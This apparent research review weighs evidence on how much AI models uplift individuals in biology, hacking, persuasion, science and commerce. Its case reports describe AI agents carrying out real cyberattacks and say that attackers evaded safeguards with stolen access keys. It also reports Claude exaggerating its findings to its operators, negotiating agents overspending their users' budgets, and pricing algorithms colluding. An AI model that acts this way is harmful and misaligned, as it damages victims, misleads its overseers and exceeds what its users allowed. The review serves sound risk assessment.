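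Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor novices who took longer.

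The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, experts scored 33%, and the best model working alone scored 49%. The novices used several models, some of them weaker, which may account for part of the gap. But they also ignored good answers, and those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better.

Novices with AI beat the models alone on one test of very difficult questions from many subjects, scoring 28% to the models' 21%. This is weak evidence that the novices added anything, because the questions were online and a few participants found them there.

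AI did not help participants with one long virology problem, for which they received the most important scientific paper at the start. Those without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because nobody had to search for the paper. If so, some of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from finding information quickly. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, and some models refused to help, so its result is less reliable than the others.

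### Why AI helped more at the computer

Few people finished the laboratory workflow, but that does not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16 in the laboratory study too, about 17 of the 77 AI users would have finished, instead of four.

A wrong step in a laboratory can ruin all the work that follows, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only one mark. Novices must also notice and describe what has gone wrong before a model can help. Hong and colleagues point out that test questions are usually written by experts using the correct technical terms, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer.

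Another explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people gain from experience but find hard to put into words. Reading about how to handle cells is a poor substitute for watching somebody do it, which would explain the popularity of YouTube.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people who rely on this barrier lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented problem takes years. They think misuse may require only the easier skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in one year and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly bioengineering contest as evidence that these easier skills are common.

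Most of those students had teachers, so their results are weak evidence about someone working alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it supports half of the argument. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves cell culture, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the Active Site records that attributes more of the participants' failures to the models. It examines a decision that participants made on a computer before starting one of the laboratory tasks, when they had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method for combining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 AI users had requested the right materials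 but only 12 went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

According to the laboratory notebooks, however, many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

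Better advice would probably not have given everyone a 41% chance of success. The 29 people who got past the decision may have been more careful than the rest, and some of the others would have failed later. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but we don't yet have measurements showing that their better advice improves what people can do.

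### Biology with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from written exercises, tests of models working alone, and the judgments of the companies that make the models.

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with new models, and some describe controlled trials in which people write plans and experts grade them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies. Anthropic found no significant improvement from AI among 30 experts in 2024. A year later, it reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64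 out of 1 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

Anthropic has also become more worried. Its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described Fable 5 as better than experts at some highly complex biological tasks and able to give a malicious person abilities they could not get anywhere else. Anthropic based these conclusions on many kinds of test, but they do not establish how often a real person would succeed.

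OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks without human guidance. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. Two leading pandemic scientists also tried to get new ideas for biological threats from the model and found it weak at this. Neither test compared people who had the model with people who did not. The scientists' result is reassuring about new threats but is little evidence of how much the model could help with known ones.

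Robots could eventually remove much of the need for manual skill. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory robot and its instruments, but people still designed the experiments and worked at the bench. A buyer would also need access to such equipment, which may be hard to get unless someone rents it out.

### Hacking

In hacking, AI has also already gone from advising people to doing the work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people three hacking challenges, each of which simulated a complete attack. Half of the participants had chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

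On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically skilled people. Neither group made much progress on the harder challenges, with or without AI, and the differences were generally not statistically significant. AI helped mostly at the beginning. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did not make them much better at the later stages. The AI's refusals to help slowed some people down.

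In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The person supervising it needed no knowledge of hacking and did little except deal with programs that had stopped responding. Human participants had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and had almost never solved them.

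The models had improved in the meantime. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks a model could reliably complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled between August 2025 and April 2026. The second test also used an agent instead of a chatbot. Without a test of the new models as chatbots, or the old ones as agents, it is hard to say which change mattered more.

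The follow-up was not a randomised trial, but the 2025 participants serve as a rough control group because they faced the same challenges. The results are strong evidence that unskilled buyers can now do things they could not do a few months earlier. But the targets were simulated systems that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues warn that AI may also be helping defenders, which such challenges cannot measure.

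### Political persuasion

Persuasion experiments have by far the largest samples, because researchers can run them online. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Several of the best models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. For one model, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

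A buyer would not need to know much about the people they wanted to persuade. Giving the AI personal information about them added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Asking it to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger OpenAI model. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg presents this as evidence that very small, widely available models can be as persuasive as huge ones. But at each turn, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on over 56,000 conversations chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from the small model.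 Someone with only a laptop could not easily have done the same.

Comparing AI with no conversation can show that AI persuades people, but not that it persuades them better than its user could. The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested this by randomly assigning 6,923 people to talk to a human or an AI, and analysed 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included former world debating champions, and the best could win up to £1,000.

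| Human persuader | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

An ordinary person who let an AI hold the conversation would therefore have increased the effect from 4.7 points to 12.9. No individual human in the debating and public studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

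The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

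AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost vanished. A campaign might need to talk to people repeatedly, which is easy for an AI if they are willing to listen. The participants were paid, and most voters would probably not spend 14 minutes texting with a stranger about taxes.

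Americans also responded more to AI than to ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. On one immigration question, a conversation with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of under a minute. Some of the difference may come from the format, because a conversation takes up more of a person's attention than a short video. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

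It may be harder to change how people feel about a candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with over 2,000 Americans in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. A shift of that size could still decide a close election if it lasted and the campaign could reach enough people.

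Even if two campaigns using the same AI cancelled each other out, the companies that make the AI could influence the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. A swindler who contacts people one at a time may face no opponent, so an AI that is better than professional fundraisers at getting money out of strangers could be very useful to them.

### When the buyer's skill matters less

In most of the biology trials, the AI gave advice and a person carried out the task. The result depended on how good the advice was, whether the person asked for it, and whether they followed it correctly. Suppose a job has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time. Working alone, it finishes the job 60% of the time. If a person carries out the AI's instructions and has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step, the chance of finishing falls to 21%.

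When an agent does the work, that loss mostly disappears, and a novice can get nearly the same result as a skilled user, as happened in RAND's hacking challenges. The persuasion experiments are similar, because the AI held the conversations itself and its user could have been bad at arguing. The 2025 trials therefore underestimate what a novice could do with a good agent, even one no more intelligent than the models in those trials.

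In the N-buyers model, N then depends more on the number of customers than on the number of experts.

Buyers still need enough skill to decide what they want and notice when the agent has failed, which is difficult in an unfamiliar subject. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain. A hacking agent can check whether it got into the computer, but somebody who asks for a drug or a weapon may have nothing to check until they make it.

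A buyer would also still have to do the physical work or find someone else to do it. Today's agents are least able to take over this part of a job, and the Active Site trial remains the best evidence of how hard it is for beginners. A superintelligence might be much better at teaching manual skills or designing methods that need fewer of them, but no experiment with present models can measure how much better.

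### Experts and novices

Some biosecurity researchers object that most of these trials study novices rather than experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a mistake, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. AI may therefore make experts dangerous years before it enables novices to succeed, and a trial that finds no uplift among novices could give false reassurance.

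The evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by OpenAI, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of biology experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25 points, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a hacking contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human teams, experienced teams gained a lot from AI while beginners had weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is not as good as a randomised one. In RAND's randomised trial, novices seemed to gain more, at least on the easiest challenge.

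People who study novices reply that there are far more of them. The United States has about 300 million people but only about 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, that makes about 300 people in the general population and an expected 0.2 among the biologists. AI that raised a biologist's chance of success from 10% to 30% would then add the same expected number of attacks as AI that raised everyone else's chance from zero to one in 7,500. An uplift to novices much too small for any trial to detect could therefore matter more than a large uplift to experts.

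That calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to kill, and that their attacks would be equally bad. It also assumes that a novice's chance can rise a little, but for a difficult enough weapon it might stay at zero until AI becomes much better and then rise quickly. The objection is strongest on timing, because trials with experts would give an earlier warning. However, nobody appears to have run a controlled laboratory trial with experts. METR notes that they are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when they are working on something new.

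Anthropic judges that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Fable 5, gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make biological or chemical weapons. As with Fable 5, Anthropic is unsure how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

A superintelligence would make the distinction between experts and novices matter less, because it would know more biology than any biologist using it. An expert's remaining advantages would be hands-on lab skills, a laboratory and colleagues who trust them.

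## Case reports of individuals and small groups who used AI to large effect

The agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges for less than $20 attacked simulated computers that nobody was defending. Criminals, spies and activists have since used similar agents against real organisations. AI companies describe some of these cases in threat reports, and security researchers have found others.

| Attack | Attacker | Skill without AI | Victims | How it came to light |
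|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, summer 2025 | One criminal | Unclear | Potentially 17 or more organisations | Anthropic did not say |
| Espionage, September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | High | A handful of about 30 targets | The activity went on long enough for Anthropic to detect it |
| Firewall break-ins, early 2026 | One person or a small group | Low to medium | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | The attacker left files where anyone could read them |
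| Political leaks, spring 2026 | One activist | Unclear | At least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic did not say |
| Website break-ins, autumn 2026 | One criminal | Unclear | Over 100 companies | The attacker left AI software exposed on the internet |

### Break-ins with little human help

In 2025, an extortionist stole data from healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal had Claude Code break into networks, choose which files to take, study the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and write the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report how many victims paid.

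The Chinese group gave Claude even more of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. But the operators had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

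A year later, one hacker started a much larger campaign with fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found the hacker's software exposed online and watched its AI agents work. They attacked more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of over 100 companies, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per successful break-in.

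About 8% of the attempts succeeded. That low rate is a problem for a spy who needs one particular company's secrets, but less so for a thief who will steal from any company and can try more websites. It is unclear how much harm the hacker did. Reuters, which identified the victims, could not establish how much data the agents took. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said its hacked site held only product support information.

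The French-speaking activist in the table did more obvious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political platform, including people's political opinions. The activist then combined stolen data with older leaks, some of which contained national health identifiers, and built a dark-web search engine where visitors could look up people connected with a political movement by name. Anthropic could not make the stolen data private again by stopping the activist from using Claude.

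The activist did not pay for any of this. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, which also made the activity look like theirs. A seller that vets its customers would therefore also have to protect their keys from theft.

Another criminal, a Russian-speaking hacker, stole access keys from one AI company and then attacked about 30 others in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach the model failed. An unreleased superintelligence would presumably attract more attackers, including some with much better resources.

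Attackers can affect far more people than the number of organisations they break into suggests. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion gang broke into one software provider and took the data of about 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, suspected members reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

In November 2026 Switzerland confirmed the first five cyberattacks in the country that used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The same month, The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reported that the single attacker who stole the dispatch records had also collected data from organisations in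 three countries.

### How much skill the attackers needed

Amazon's account of the firewall break-ins best shows what an attacker could do without AI, because Amazon's investigators could read the attacker's notes. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian speaker, or a small group, with low-to-medium technical ability who used at least two commercial AI services. In about five weeks, they broke into firewalls that lacked basic protections such as strong passwords. Amazon thinks this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

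AI let the attackers reach far more targets, but it did not make them much more skilled, and they did badly whenever a target had better defences. The AI gave them technically accurate plans, but they could not adapt when conditions differed, and their notes record repeated failures. They usually moved on to an easier victim.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, finds a similar division: some users get programs with limited functions that they can hardly improve, while AI is "a true force multiplier" for sophisticated attackers. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said when discussing the 2025 extortion case that one sophisticated person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated people.

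Some attackers who sound like amateurs have training. Anthropic traced one operation against about 50 organisations to a group in China that included two undergraduates. Both were studying computing and communications, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group's AI agents searched for unknown software flaws around the clock, and one automated search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

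North Korean workers who take remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences are a better example of AI replacing skill. Anthropic reported in 2025 that they appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they held well-paid engineering jobs. Their wages were meant to fund the country's weapons programmes. Earlier workers in the same scheme had needed extensive training.

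The autumn 2026 break-ins suggest that hackers, too, may soon need much less expertise. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in one of those. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, was impressed. The hacker did so little that it is hard to tell how skilled they were.

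Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. If later agents can organise their own work, that advantage may disappear too.

### Weapons, biology and propaganda

In the cases that didn't involve hacking, most of the people in Anthropic's 2026 report already had expertise, equipment or an institution behind them. In northern Yemen, a group developing a guided rocket used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

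Claude replaced some of the group's engineers, but the group supplied the rocket and a place to launch it. A subscriber with neither would have got much less from Claude. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the group still had simulation tools it could run without Claude.

The report's five biology cases involved working scientists, most of them on state-supported projects, rather than lone amateurs. The scientists or the services they used had evaded Anthropic's access controls. Their research could have led to treatments as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. The safeguards limited one influenza researcher to weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another user had the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour.

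Anthropic says these cases are not evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. But they show how hard it is to restrict only harmful research, because a scientist can make the same request for a good or bad reason. In the toxin cases, the safeguards let most of the work through by design, because their purpose was to stop novices from making known weapons.

Another limit is that propagandists have to find an audience, which the researchers in the persuasion experiments did not have to do. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and backed the sites with hundreds of fake social media accounts. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Hardly any real people seem to have responded to most of the articles.

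### What the reports leave out

No seller can see everything that attackers do with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an attacker may use different models at different stages. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no record with any seller. Amazon and Fagerland learned as much as they did because the attackers had left their own files or software exposed, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented in these reports.

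Sellers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical. The examples make Claude look powerful and Anthropic look watchful, although they also show that Anthropic's safeguards failed for a while. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the attacks in the report do not show how much damage people could do with those models if the safeguards failed.

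Failed attacks get less attention, but some are on record. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a hacker whose AI-led attacks could not get past login checks. The hacker then succeeded with conventional methods, so counting the whole campaign as a success for AI would be wrong.

In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to write a program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own errors probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the software's maker, which fixed the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company's discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and nobody knows how many victims there would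 have been.

Sources can disagree about whether an attack happened at all. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) accepts reports that a hacker used Claude to steal sensitive government data, although the authorities denied the breach.

None of these cases has a control group. Criminals extorted companies and stole passwords long before they had AI, and Anthropic found that the attacks in its 2026 report used familiar methods. Anthropic also claims that a year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. This is an expert judgment, and RAND's experiments make it plausible, but nobody can rerun the attacks without Claude to check.

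*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to November 17. AI carried out some of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). Some of the increase may come from investigators and journalists paying more attention. The evidence for many entries is also thin, since only 57 of the 289 attacks recorded since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

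### Discoveries by one person and a model

The same abilities let a single researcher find a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, in 60 hours. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with the researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, at a cost of about $100,000.

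Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking the key. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore cut the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, which a well-funded attacker might manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery prevented harm. A criminal who found the same attack after banks had adopted HAWK could have kept it secret and used it. Most individuals couldn't afford the $100,000, but the extortionist of 2025 demanded more than that from some victims.

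Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous result of this kind. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

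Alpöge is a professional mathematician and guided Claude's approach for much of the work. But Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." To find out how much his guidance mattered, someone would have to give the same model to people with less training and see how far they got.

Alpöge also benefited from working at Anthropic, which gave him access to an unreleased model that a better mathematician elsewhere could not have bought. Mythos Preview, the model in the HAWK case, never went on general sale either. These two cases are good evidence of what one person can do with an exceptionally strong AI, but weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do at the time.

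AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone could buy this model. If it had worked the whole time, the job would have cost about $135 at the earlier estimate of $22.50 an hour.

Besides Church, other people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of the list since mid-September. Once a public model was good enough, many people could solve ciphers within weeks that codebreakers had failed to solve for centuries.

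All of these problems suited an AI because its user could recognise a correct answer. A wrong decipherment usually produces nonsense, and Lean rejects a faulty proof. The work also required no factory, laboratory or permit.

### Very small companies

AI can also help a few people build a valuable business. In June 2025 the website company Wix paid $80 million in cash for Base44, which let customers create software by describing it to an AI. TechCrunch's *6-month-old, solo-owned vibe coder Base44 sells to Wix for $80M cash* (2025) reports that Maor Shlomo was its only owner and that it had eight employees. Shlomo said the company made a $189,000 profit in May.

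The sale price is better evidence of Base44's worth than a founder's estimate would be, because Wix had to pay it. But Shlomo had already founded a data company. Base44 was also selling an AI product when demand for such products was very high, so a bakery or a plumbing firm could not expect to grow as quickly by using AI.

Base44's customers could use its product to build their own businesses, including ones that competed with each other, so part of the advantage each customer gained was power relative to others.

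### When everyone can write a paper

Scientific publishing shows what can happen when many people gain the same ability at about the same time. Researchers use arXiv to share papers before formal peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reports that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

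From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have prevented an even larger increase, but a limit on each person can't hold down the total if enough new people submit. For example, 25,000 people could submit 50,000 papers a month without breaking the rule. An AI seller that limited each customer's use would face the same problem.

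STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a similar surge. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The organisers had already limited each author to five papers. Authors must also be named on a public list of submissions and supply a video of one of them explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

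More papers could be very good for the world if they contain more true and useful results, and anyone can use a new theorem no matter how many others there are. But authors also compete for places at STOC and for reviewers' attention. If the conference had room for 200 papers, doubling submissions from 800 to 1,600 would cut the average chance of acceptance from 25% to 12.5%. If each paper needed three reviews, reviewers would have to write 4,800 reviews instead of 2,400.

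AI can help with reviewing too, and STOC allows reviewers to use it. AI review may be enough for a proof that a computer can check, but someone still has to decide which of 1,600 correct papers are worth reading. When writing a paper takes a few hours, authors have less reason to hold back weak ones, even though everyone would benefit if they held them back.

The surge has also made it harder to judge researchers. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a hiring proposal from a group of theory professors. They want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

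## Experiments and incidents with many interacting AI agents

AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate for their users interact directly, unlike the systems involved when one scientist writes a paper with AI and another reviews it with AI. Researchers have built markets and games to see what happens when agents interact this way.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name three ways in which a group of AI agents can fail.

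Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if all drivers follow it, but the two copies followed different rules and failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without this training failed in only two of 40.

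Agents with different aims are in conflict when they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any, as in wars and many lawsuits. In the GovSim games, agents share a fishing lake, a pasture, or an environment that their factories pollute. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all take too much. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource alive only 54% of the time.

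Agents collude when they cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. These algorithms are much simpler than today's language models. The station owners may not have told them to collude, since an algorithm can learn by itself that keeping prices high is profitable.

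### Whether the person with the stronger agent wins

In December 2025 Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them on the company's messaging system. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

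Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, purely for research. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku, and got better prices. Among items that sold in at least two versions of the market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

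The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard, as some people did, had no statistically significant effect on how much they sold or what they paid.

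Most of the price advantage came from having a stronger model than the other party. If the two effects add together, giving Opus to both the buyer and the seller changes the price by only 23 cents.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found large differences among nine models that haggled over cars, electronics and real estate. Each model bargained as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

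The choice of seller model affected the discount more than the choice of buyer model. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling to GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points between the best and worst models buying from it. If this holds in real shops, a consumer who pays for a better agent may gain less than a retailer who does the same.

OpenAI's o3 was the best at moving the price in its own favour, but it completed fewer deals than average and did not make the most money. Buying agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts on the same products. They tended to settle early, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Some agents also spent more than their users had allowed or sold goods below cost.

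Other experiments suggest that today's agents are not very good strategists. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and the results depended heavily on the opening offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that models mostly ignored their bargaining power. Sellers with poor alternatives still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one.

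A stronger agent can also help both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models on supply-chain contracts, where a good deal benefits both the buyer and the supplier. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left their own side worse off.

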